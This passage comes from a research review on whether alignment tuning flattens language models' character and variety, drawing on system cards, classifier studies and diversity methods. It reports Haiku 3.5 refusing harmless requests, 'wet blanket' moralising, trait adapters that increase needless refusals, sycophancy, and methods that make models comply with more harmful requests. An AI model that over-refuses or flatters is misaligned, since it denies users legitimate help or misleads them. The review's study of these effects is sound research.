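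All these differences are small compared with those between conversations. If positions on an axis follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.33 means a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Opus 4.6 about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. The choice among the three models accounts for only about 3% of the variation on that axis. The four axes together capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values across conversations.

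The study also measures a model's average leaning, not its range. A model that is mildly warm with everyone could have the same average as one with a wider range that is very warm with some users and severe with others. The study includes no Haiku model, so it can't show whether Anthropic's smallest tier has a weaker character.

Claude's character also varied by language, with the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian. Anthropic notes that two people asking about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might form different impressions of its quality. Testing a model only in English could therefore misjudge how warm it is with many of its users.

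Anthropic thinks its character training probably contributed to the differences between models, but it hasn't traced them to particular training decisions. Claude did the labelling, so any blind spots it shares with the models under study would affect the results.

### Small models of the same generation

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 partly fills the gap left by the values study. A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran before releasing a model. In one of these tests, an auditor model held 830 conversations with Haiku 4.5 and scored traits such as how much emotion it expressed and how positively it spoke of itself. Haiku 4.5 had a similar persona to Sonnet 4.5, a larger model released shortly before it. Both were less emotive and less positive than earlier Claude models.

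Here too, the generation mattered more than the tier. Two other tests in the system card show the same pattern:

| | Haiku 3.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 4.26% | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| Uneven treatment of opposing political views | 38.7% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

In the second test, a model argues for each side of a political issue, and the score is how often the two answers differ substantially in features such as length, tone or hedging. This roughly tests one kind of steerable range, since a model that argues only one side well is harder to steer to the other. The table covers only answers without extended reasoning. When Anthropic included answers written after extended reasoning, Haiku 4.5's rate was 10% and Sonnet 4.5's was 3.3%, so the smaller model was somewhat less even-handed overall.

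Haiku 3.5 refused many more harmless requests than its successor, Haiku 4.5, including a question about which signs of radicalisation parents should look for. Its refusals also tended to be brief, while Haiku 4.5 gave longer and more empathetic replies to people in crisis. Haiku 4.5 still responded harmlessly to harmful requests almost as often as Haiku 3.5 did (99.4% of the time, compared with 99.7%).

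The system card also gives some support to the claim that safety training flattens personality. Anthropic believes that the new models became less emotive and less positive at least partly because it tried to reduce sycophancy, meaning excessive praise and validation of bad ideas. It adds that reducing sycophancy doesn't inevitably have this effect.

This account of what the model's character lost comes from Anthropic, which developed the model and has seen the training data. But it is a judgment, not the result of training the same model with and without the effort to reduce sycophancy. The test conversations were mostly designed to provoke misbehaviour, so they may not show how the models sound when a user wants company or a story. A less positive character also isn't necessarily a blander one, since a critic who praises only good books can have a more distinctive voice than one who praises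 everything.

Claude Sonnet 5, a later release, shows a similar pattern. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Anthropic doesn't say that one change caused the other. It also rates Sonnet 5 as less aligned than its recent Opus and Mythos models, so a difference in voice between these tiers could reflect the success of their alignment tuning as well as their size.

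Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 may be similar because of shared training. Both learned partly from reasoning text that earlier models had written, and Anthropic was trying to give both the same general character. Their similarity shows that a small model can have much the same default character as a larger one, but size could still affect character when developers don't try to shape it.

### Shared ideas and distinct voices

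*Artificial Hivemind* argues that different models' answers are strikingly alike, though products from different companies should sound different if developers' decisions shape default character. In its main experiment, 25 models each answered 100 open-ended requests from real conversations 50 times. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two tiers of Alibaba's Qwen family both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

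The similarity scores in *Artificial Hivemind* are weaker evidence of convergence than they look, because the reported range starts at about 0.7, which is what Schaeffer and colleagues measured between answers with different ideas. The evidence is stronger for pairs of answers from the same model. About 61% of these had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas.

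Labelling the ideas in models' answers gives clearer evidence that models share them than similarity scores do. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude read 2,150 metaphors for time that 43 open models had written for the original study. A river appeared in 90.2% of them. This doesn't show that models are less varied than people, who have compared time to a river since antiquity. The researchers tried to collect human answers to three prompts for comparison, but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

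Models that share an idea can still present it differently. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 132 answers, all from five of the models, offered a choice of several metaphors instead of one. One model did this in 86% of its answers, while the five OpenAI models never did. The river was the most common metaphor overall, but a user would have had quite different experiences with a model that offered a choice and one that wrote a single sentence.

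Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how distinct models' voices are. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five assistants (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3), then had it identify which model had written each new answer. It was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% by chance. These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably have different habits.

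To find out what made the voices recognisable, the researchers altered the answers and trained new classifiers on the results:

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, such as headings and bold text | 73.1% |
| Paraphrases by another model | 91.4% |
| Translations into Chinese | 91.8% |
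| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

Much of the difference is in small habits of wording. GPT-4o often used words such as "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often used phrases such as "based on". Such habits can make a model easy to identify without giving it much personality. But the classifiers still did well after paraphrasing and translation, which should remove many of these habits, so the models probably also differed in which points they made and how they arranged them. The accuracy on summaries, nearly three times chance, supports this.

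Models could produce these results even if they had converged on the same ideas. Suppose two models always compare time to a river, but one always calls the river patient and the other always calls it silent. A classifier could tell them apart every time, but a user looking for a new metaphor would gain nothing by switching between them.

The same example shows that distinct voices don't imply a wide range. If each model used both adjectives equally often, its answers would be more varied, but the classifier would do no better than chance. High accuracy may partly reflect how consistently each model repeats its habits. Sun and colleagues identified tuned models from four families 96.3% of the time and their base versions 87.3% of the time. Tuning may have made the models' voices more distinct, more repetitive, or both. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the tuned models answered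 chat prompts while the base models continued web text.

*StoryScope* (2026) finds that AI-written stories clustered in a shared region of narrative features, with tidy, single-track plots and over-explained themes, while human stories were more diverse. A classifier could still tell the models apart. Events in Claude's stories escalated little, GPT used many dream sequences, and Gemini tended to describe characters from the outside. *Artificial Hivemind* lacks this comparison with human stories. But if the human stories came from many authors, we would expect them to vary more than stories from a handful of models, so the comparison doesn't show that a model has less range than an individual writer.

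### Voice, size and tuning data

Sun and colleagues also tested how much size affects a model's voice. They trained a classifier to distinguish four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. It was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. For the four tuned models from different companies, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, accuracy was 96.3%. So the companies' different data and methods seem to affect a model's voice much more than the model's size does.

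The classifier had trouble telling the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models apart (63.1% accuracy, with chance at 50%), but it distinguished the 72-billion-parameter model from each of the others about 85% of the time. The largest model might write differently because of its size or because its training differed. Accuracy shows only that two models' answers differ, not which model has the stronger character.

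Two more experiments give the best evidence about where a model's voice comes from, because the researchers controlled the tuning data. In the first, they fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance, so tuning on shared data removed most of the difference between them.

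In the second, they made two copies of the Qwen2.5 7B base model and fine-tuned one on answers from Llama and the other on answers from Gemma. A classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time. The copies were the same size and had the same base training, so the difference came from the tuning data.

These experiments help explain how products can differ so much between releases, since a developer can change a model's recognisable voice by changing its training examples. They also suggest that voices could converge when one model is trained on another's outputs. When the classifier was trained without Grok's answers and then had to match them to one of the other models, it chose ChatGPT 82.8% of the time. Training on ChatGPT's outputs could explain this, but so could similar instructions to the people who wrote or rated the training examples.

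The researchers didn't test whether a copy of Qwen that sounds like Llama by default can still sound like Gemma when asked, so the experiments don't show how much range the model keeps.

### What users' complaints can show

Some users protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, which is good evidence that they noticed and valued a difference in default character. The cause of that difference is hard to infer from the protests because GPT-5 was a new model with new tuning, and OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model. The instructions and settings around the model may have changed too.

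Anthropic's comment about sycophancy suggests one possible explanation. If an older model praises people too readily, a less sycophantic replacement will probably seem colder, even if it can write in just as many voices. Some of GPT-4o's admirers may have missed its flattery, but they may also have missed its humour, its imagination or its habit of matching their tone. A complaint that the new model feels less human could be about any of these.

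Attachment also makes users' reports harder to interpret. Someone who has talked to one model for months has learned how to get good answers from it and may prefer its style partly because it is familiar. Users who like the new model or don't notice a change have less reason to write about it, so those who protest are not a random sample.

A product's voice can change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* lists dated versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions its apps give the model before a conversation begins, including versions from January and November 2026. A user who thought Haiku 4.5 had become duller during that year might have been noticing new instructions rather than new training. Milička and colleagues found that a long system prompt can noticeably change GPT-3.5 Turbo's style.

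System prompts could also create differences between tiers. The November version describes Haiku 4.5 as "a fast model for quick questions". If that description makes its answers shorter and plainer, users may attribute the effect to the model's size. The values study has the same problem because it used conversations from Claude.ai, so it compared each model together with whatever instructions the app gave it.

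A blind test could separate some of these causes. Researchers could send the same requests to an old and a new model with identical system prompts and remove the models' names from the answers. They would then ask both long-standing users of the old model and people who had never used it which answers they prefer. If only the long-standing users preferred the old model's answers, familiarity would be a likely explanation. If both groups did, the cause would more probably lie in the models themselves, though the test couldn't show whether it was their size or their tuning.

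Users' impressions sometimes match measurements. Claude.ai users had commented that Opus 4.7 hedged more than other models, and the values study found that the model leaned towards caution and candor. Anthropic sees this match as a sign that its method detects real differences. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had made the comparison without knowing the models' reputations, but it gives some reason to take widespread complaints of this kind seriously.

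Impressions of how size affects a model's writing are harder to check. In *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* (2025), the essayist Gwern Branwen suggests that "big model smell", a quality he finds in large models but not in small ones, may be hard to beat in creative work. He also warns that small models whose output has lost its variety will tempt writers because they are easy to run, but will hold them back.

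Branwen's remark could be right about fiction even though small models often gave more varied answers than large ones in the controlled comparisons. His method is to have a model generate many ideas, rank them and keep the best, so he benefits from variety only among good ideas. By that measure, larger models wrote more diverse stories in Shypula and colleagues' experiments. However, Branwen gives no measurements, and the large models he prefers may also have had better data or different tuning.

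## Whether range can be kept without losing capability

A general tradeoff between capability and expression would mean that no available model or method can make a model more expressive without making it less capable or less safe. This is a much stronger claim than saying that capable models tend to be less expressive, or that one way of training them reduces their range. Four invented models, scored out of 10, show the difference:

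| Model | Range | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 8 |
| D | 6 | 8 |

Range and capability have a strong negative correlation among A, B and C. If a developer trained C from A, that training reduced range by 7 points. But D is as capable as C and has a much wider range, so a model can reach C's capability without being as narrow. If D is also as safe as C, it is a counterexample to the general claim. It doesn't show that a model can keep all its range without losing something else, because D still has less range than A, and improving D further may require giving something up.

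A fair test of a method therefore starts from one model and measures whether its range grows while its capability and safety stay the same. The test should also specify which kind of range it measures, since a method could strengthen a model's default character while making the model harder to steer.

### A correlation that depends on the grouping

*Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) reports a tradeoff between alignment and diversity in six assistants with 4 to 9 billion parameters. The assistants played respondents from 14 countries and answered 31 questions from the World Values Survey. Alignment here means how close each answer came to the real respondent's, not how helpful or safe the model is. Diversity means how much a model's answers differed between respondents from different countries, so it tests steerable range.

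The researchers then fine-tuned each model on other respondents' answers to the same questions, once with all 14 countries and once without the United States and Australia. Alignment rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. Diversity fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to between 0.5 and 10.6, compared with 37.9 for the real respondents.

| Group | Models | Correlation of alignment and diversity | p-value |
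|---|---|---|---|
| Before cultural fine-tuning | 6 | −0.91 | 0.012 |
| Fine-tuned on all countries | 6 | −0.61 | 0.195 |
| Fine-tuned without two countries | 6 | −0.54 | 0.273 |
| Both fine-tuned groups | 12 | −0.47 | 0.122 |
| All | 18 | −0.93 | under 0.001 |

The strong correlation across all 18 models largely reflects the difference between models before and after fine-tuning. Within the fine-tuned groups, the correlation is still negative but not statistically significant. With only six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to reach significance, so these results don't show that the relationship disappears. The six starting models had already been through ordinary alignment tuning, so the study can't show how that tuning affected their range.

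The scoring method favours answers that vary little. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question, 40% answer no, and nothing in their profiles predicts their answers. A model that always says yes matches 60% of them and has a diversity of zero. A model that says yes for a random 60% of its personas matches only 52% of them, with a diversity of 48%. At the study's temperature setting of zero, even a model that gave "yes" exactly the right probability would say it every time. Some of the measured collapse could therefore come from models learning the survey's proportions.

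That can't explain all of the lost variety. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, nearly all the fine-tuned models chose "Do not trust very much" for every persona, although 53.8% of the real respondents chose "Trust somewhat". The scoring gives partial credit for nearby answers, but an answer that more than half of people chose always scores best. On this question, the models therefore lost variety without the expected gain in accuracy. The study shows a drawback of supervised fine-tuning on survey answers, but it doesn't establish that every method has the same drawback.

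### What became of the alignment tax

An older version of the tradeoff concerned only capability. In 2021 and 2022, researchers used "alignment tax" to mean the ability a model might lose when developers made it more helpful and safe. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, did worse than its predecessor on some public language tests. OpenAI reduced the drop by mixing pretraining text into the tuning.

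Tuned models now show little sign of lost capability on ordinary tests. Sorensen and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on eight tests of general ability, with worked examples in the prompt. Tuning significantly raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in only 2. Worked examples help base models by showing what a task requires, so the setup, if anything, favored them.

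The same models lost more when the examples showed something they couldn't have known in advance, such as how a particular person answers surveys. On these tasks, tuning lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what preference tuning teaches. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning gives models strong expectations that examples can't easily override, or trains them too heavily on tasks with one right answer. In these three model families, ordinary tuning mostly preserved general ability but reduced one kind of steerable range.

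### Whether playing a character costs ability

If a model's range of expression trades off against its capability, giving it an unusual personality might make it worse at other tasks. Two groups tested this with the Big Five, the standard personality traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, prompted five models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, to adopt personalities described by lists of adjectives. The prompt for low conscientiousness, which included "extremely lazy", "extremely negligent" and "extremely careless", lowered scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and on several tests related to safety. In some models, the safety-related scores changed while MMLU scores barely changed.

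A careless character should get exam questions wrong, so part of the drop may come from the model playing its role well. The prompt also doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model should recover its ability once the prompt is removed. A lower score doesn't always mean less safety, either. One of the tests, WMDP, measures knowledge that could help someone make weapons, and getting more of its questions wrong doesn't make a model more dangerous. A better test of the tradeoff would require both the voice and the right answer, for example by having the model explain a proof correctly in the voice of a lazy student.

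Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, changed the models' activations instead. They found neurons associated with high or low levels of each trait and strengthened or suppressed them as the model ran. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten settings raised average scores on IFEval, the instruction-following test, by 10.9 to 15.1 points, but lowered scores on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems. Low extraversion caused the largest drop, 39.5 points.

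Steering toward opposite personalities moved the scores in the same direction. If high and low conscientiousness both make a model better at following instructions and worse at reasoning, the cause may be the disturbance to its neurons rather than the personality. Disturbing the same number of unrelated neurons would help show which. The baseline for instruction following looks odd. Without steering, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 41.4%, below the 7-billion version's 44.6%, although it did better on all five other tests. Something in the test setup may have lowered the unsteered scores, which would exaggerate the gains from steering.

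Across models and tests, scores under high and low openness differed by an average of 12 points, compared with 4 for neuroticism. So even if steering always reduces capability somewhat, the size of the reduction depends on the character the model is steered toward.

In five versions of Qwen2.5, the effects on reasoning and mathematics also varied with size. They were largest at 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion, while the effects on instruction following remained strong. The smallest version scored only 11.7% on BBH without steering, so its score had little room to fall, which may explain part of the rise up to 7 billion. The fall at 14 billion suggests that a sufficiently capable model can take on a personality and still reason well, but this evidence comes from only one model. Fitz and colleagues suggest the opposite trend for prompts, with stronger models reacting more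 because they are better at acting as instructed.

### Asking for several answers at once

The easiest way to recover variety is to change the request. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of lost variety, recommend verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each instead of asking for one joke. They reason that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to each kind of request, so it produces a familiar joke when asked for one joke and a varied set when asked for a distribution.

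In poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling raised variety of meaning to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level from ordinary prompts. After DPO, Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, kept 23.8% of the base model's variety when asked for one poem at a time and 66.8% with verbalized sampling. Its parameters were the same in both cases, so much of the apparent loss came from how the model responded to requests for a single poem.

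Stating the probabilities may matter less than asking for several answers. People rated how different pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a plain list, without probabilities, produced 93% of the improvement for jokes, about a third for poems, and almost none for stories. Liu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from asking for probabilities on simple questions with many valid answers. When they added this request to two list prompts, the share of valid answers that GPT-4o had covered after 50 answers changed by −5.5 points with one prompt and +0.5 with the other. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the changes were +1.3 and +7.2 points. Switching between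 the two list prompts made a larger difference, 11 to 22 points.

The basic version of verbalized sampling made creative writing somewhat worse, though less so in larger models, and asking for too many answers in one request also lowers quality. More elaborate versions, in which the model reasons first or gives further batches of answers over several turns, avoided the drop and improved quality in the larger models. The larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as the smaller ones. We would expect the opposite if range and capability were in direct conflict, because the most capable models would have the least variety left to recover.

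### Switching models in the middle of a sentence

A base model and its tuned version have opposite strengths. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, drew ten answers per prompt from both versions of Llama 3 8B:

| Version | Distinct answers out of 10 | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Tuned | 2.58 | 7.62 |

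By these figures, the base model is 3.15 times as diverse as the tuned model, and the tuned model scores 5.95 times as high for quality. The quality ratio shouldn't be taken literally, because it depends on where the scale starts and the base model's score is close to the bottom of the 1-to-10 scale. Many of the base model's eight distinct answers were probably useless.

BACo has a base model and its tuned version write each answer together. At each word boundary, a rule determines which one continues. In the most successful version, the tuned model handles punctuation and formatting. For other text, the base model writes the next word if its most likely token has a probability below some threshold, and otherwise the tuned model writes it. Suppose the threshold is 30% and the answer so far is "This summer you should visit". If the base model's most likely destination has a probability of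 only 12%, many places would fit, so the base model continues. If it writes "the Grand", the next word is almost certainly "Canyon", so the tuned model takes over. With a higher threshold, the base model writes more of the text.

The researchers tried many thresholds, plotted variety against quality and measured the area under the curve, where a larger area means a better combination of the two. Averaged over their measures, the area was 0.40 for BACo, 0.19 for the tuned model sampled at a range of temperatures and 0.26 for the best rival method. The method gained almost nothing when it used two tuned models to generate the text, so the base model seems essential.

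Most of the average gain seems to come from mixing the two models at all, and less from the rule for switching between them. On one set of prompts, switching at random gave an area of 0.45, against 0.47 for the best rule. Wang and colleagues point out, however, that random switching did much worse on some measures of meaning.

Four annotators judged BACo's answers more diverse than the tuned model's on 79% of one set of prompts and 64% of another. They also rated BACo's answers higher for quality, 4.04 against 2.83 out of 5 on the first set, although an automatic judge had scored the two almost equally. On school mathematics problems, BACo's solutions were more varied than the tuned model's at a similar accuracy. This is close to the kind of counterexample model D represents.

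The method's main drawback is the extra computation. In the researchers' prototype, an answer took 22.9 seconds instead of 9.8, and memory use nearly doubled. Answers sometimes stopped too early when thresholds were high. The method also requires a base model, which companies rarely release for their commercial products.

### Training for variety

Other researchers change the tuning itself to preserve variety. Wang and colleagues describe several ways to do this with preference tuning. Some replace the usual KL penalty with another measure of distance from the starting model. Others reward a set of answers for differing from one another, or weight training examples so that good but unusual answers count for more. Even a small bonus can offset an answer's low starting probability, according to the formula for the optimum of reward training.

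According to Sorensen and colleagues, several recent methods of this kind have somewhat improved the balance between diversity and validity, but they require retraining, and users can't adjust the result afterwards. Wang and colleagues also warn that changing the model's probabilities can weaken its safety and helpfulness.

Two methods from autumn 2026 let the user control which kind of answer a model gives. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with special tokens, each meant to select a different mode of answering. *PRISM* (2026) also teaches a model to produce different modes on demand, then uses them in reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Varied attempts help there because a model that makes the same attempt at a problem every time can't learn from the reward which approach works better. PRISM preserved variety during this training, whereas variety collapsed when training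 started from standard supervised fine-tuning.

Here variety is a means to capability. Most of the Olmo 3 models trained by reinforcement learning alone gained too little ability to show whether the two can grow together. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues offers better evidence. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition mathematics questions in several different ways, and the researchers fine-tuned three small Qwen models on each set. The models' average accuracy on three mathematics tests was:

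| How the questions were written | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.8% |
| One question per request | 30.6% |
| Plain list | 34.3% |
| Verbalized sampling over several turns | 37.5% |

Training on the questions written one at a time made the models slightly worse, while training on the more varied set from verbalized sampling improved them. The prompts may also have changed the questions' difficulty or quality, so variety may not be the cause of the difference.

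Spectrum Tuning goes furthest in training directly for range. Sorensen and colleagues assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, such as surveys, poems in a set form and draws from random distributions. Each training example contains a description followed by many outputs from the same source, for instance one person's answers to a series of questions. The model learns only from predicting the outputs. When it predicts the first one, it has only the description to go on, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. When it predicts later ones, it has to adjust to the outputs it has already seen.

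Each model gave 100 answers to each of 22 tasks with checkable answers. Given only a description of the task, Gemma 3 12B produced an average of 40.5 distinct valid answers after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 6.2 for Google's tuned version. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 37.4 and 24.0. The base models gave varied answers, but less than 20% were valid. Spectrum Tuning had the best combination of variety and validity in eight of nine comparisons. It also matched the proportions of human answers at least as well as the base model in 20 of 21 comparisons.

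On general capability tests, the new models performed about as well as their base models and worse than the ordinary tuned ones. They also often ignored precise instructions such as "In five words". The new version of Gemma therefore has more range than Google's version but is less capable. Sorensen and colleagues think that giving the best single chat answer and giving a wide range of answers may be fundamentally in tension, and that developers may need separate models for the two.

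One of their control experiments suggests that there may be no general tradeoff between range and capability. When they applied Spectrum Tuning to the companies' tuned models instead of the base models, the average number of distinct valid answers from a description alone rose from 11.7 to 33.4, close to the 36.7 they reached from the base models. Evidently, a wide range could still be recovered after ordinary tuning. It would be useful to measure next whether these models also kept their ability to follow instructions, because that would be strong evidence against a general tradeoff.

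### Adding a character

Variety is only one part of expression, and tuning can also give a model a more distinctive default character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave 11 characters to each of three small assistants: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Lambert's sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama came from this project.

Each character starts from about ten handwritten statements in the first person, such as a promise to bring some levity to serious subjects. A larger model answers prompts while following the statements, and the small model answers without them. DPO then trains the small model to prefer the larger model's answers. In a second stage, the small model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and trains on them. The conversations were much more varied than the reflections, and the researchers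 found that including them improved the trained model's writing.

In a test of whether training had changed the character, each model chose one of two traits and adopted it without naming it, and a judge guessed which one it had picked. Repeating this 25,000 times with pairs from a list of about 150 traits gave a ranking of each model's preferences. Training made these preferences much stronger and suppressed opposing traits. The trained characters also held up better against attempts to break them than characters created with prompts or by steering activations. Performance on common capability tests changed little or not at all.

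This is a fairly direct counterexample to the general claim for default character, at least in small models, but it may not be one for steerable range. A sarcastic model that resists attempts to break its character might also resist a user who sincerely asks it to be gentle. Training also made the three models more alike. The average correlation between their trait rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87, so a user who switches from a poetic Llama to a poetic Qwen might notice less difference than before.

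A 2026 extension of the method makes character easier to adjust. It trains a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, to raise or lower each Big Five trait in models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. A developer can strengthen an adapter, reverse it or add several together, so one model can have many default characters. Single adapters usually had little effect on capability. Combining adapters at high strength lowered scores on exam questions, but the drop appeared much smaller in larger models.

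The adapters also affected safety. In Llama 3.1 8B, lowering agreeableness made the model comply with more harmful requests. Raising it made the model harder to trick into harmful answers but also made it refuse more harmless requests. Raising agreeableness and conscientiousness together kept most of the safety benefit with few extra refusals. A more pronounced character can therefore come with better safety behaviour, depending on the character.

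However, the method can have unintended effects. An adapter meant to leave all five traits unchanged affected how often the model apologised for mistakes it hadn't made, and the effect was almost as large as that of the adapter for high agreeableness.

### Safety and the most capable models

Adding variety could undo safety training even if capability is unchanged. Suppose a tuned model refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times out of 10,000 and gives a harmful answer once. A crude way to add variety is to take the square root of both probabilities and rescale them to sum to one, which would raise the chance of a harmful answer from 0.01% to about 1%. Better methods may add variety only where it's harmless, but confirming that requires a safety test.

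| Method | Most capable models tested | Safety results |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized sampling | Leading commercial models of 2025 | No loss reported |
| Base and tuned models together | Llama 3.1 70B | None in the main experiments |
| Spectrum Tuning | Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters | None in the main experiments |
| Open Character Training | Models with 4 to 8 billion parameters | Tests of whether the character persists, not of harmful answers |
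| Trait adapters | Models with up to 32 billion parameters | Better or worse, depending on the trait |

The case for keeping range without losing capability is strongest for verbalized sampling. Zhang and colleagues report that it doesn't reduce safety or factual accuracy, and they tested it on models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. These models are no longer the most capable, but the method's gains were larger in stronger models, which is a reason to expect it to keep working. However, that trend is based on only two pairs of models, and newer models may have lost variety that a different prompt can't recover.

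BACo raises a more obvious concern because it hands part of the writing to a model without safety training. Wang and colleagues warn that greater diversity might amplify harmful output and recommend using their method with content filters. Sorensen and colleagues also leave open whether companies can offer highly steerable models while maintaining safety constraints. The decoding method that helped models play immoral characters added very little unsafe text in Qwen3-8B. That is encouraging, but the method did not use a base model, so the result may not apply to BACo.

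Outside researchers can try verbalized sampling on any commercial model. They usually can't test the other methods on the most capable ones, because those methods require access to the parameters, the token probabilities or the original base model. The companies that own these models could run the tests, comparing the same model before and after each method on the same measures of range, capability and safety.
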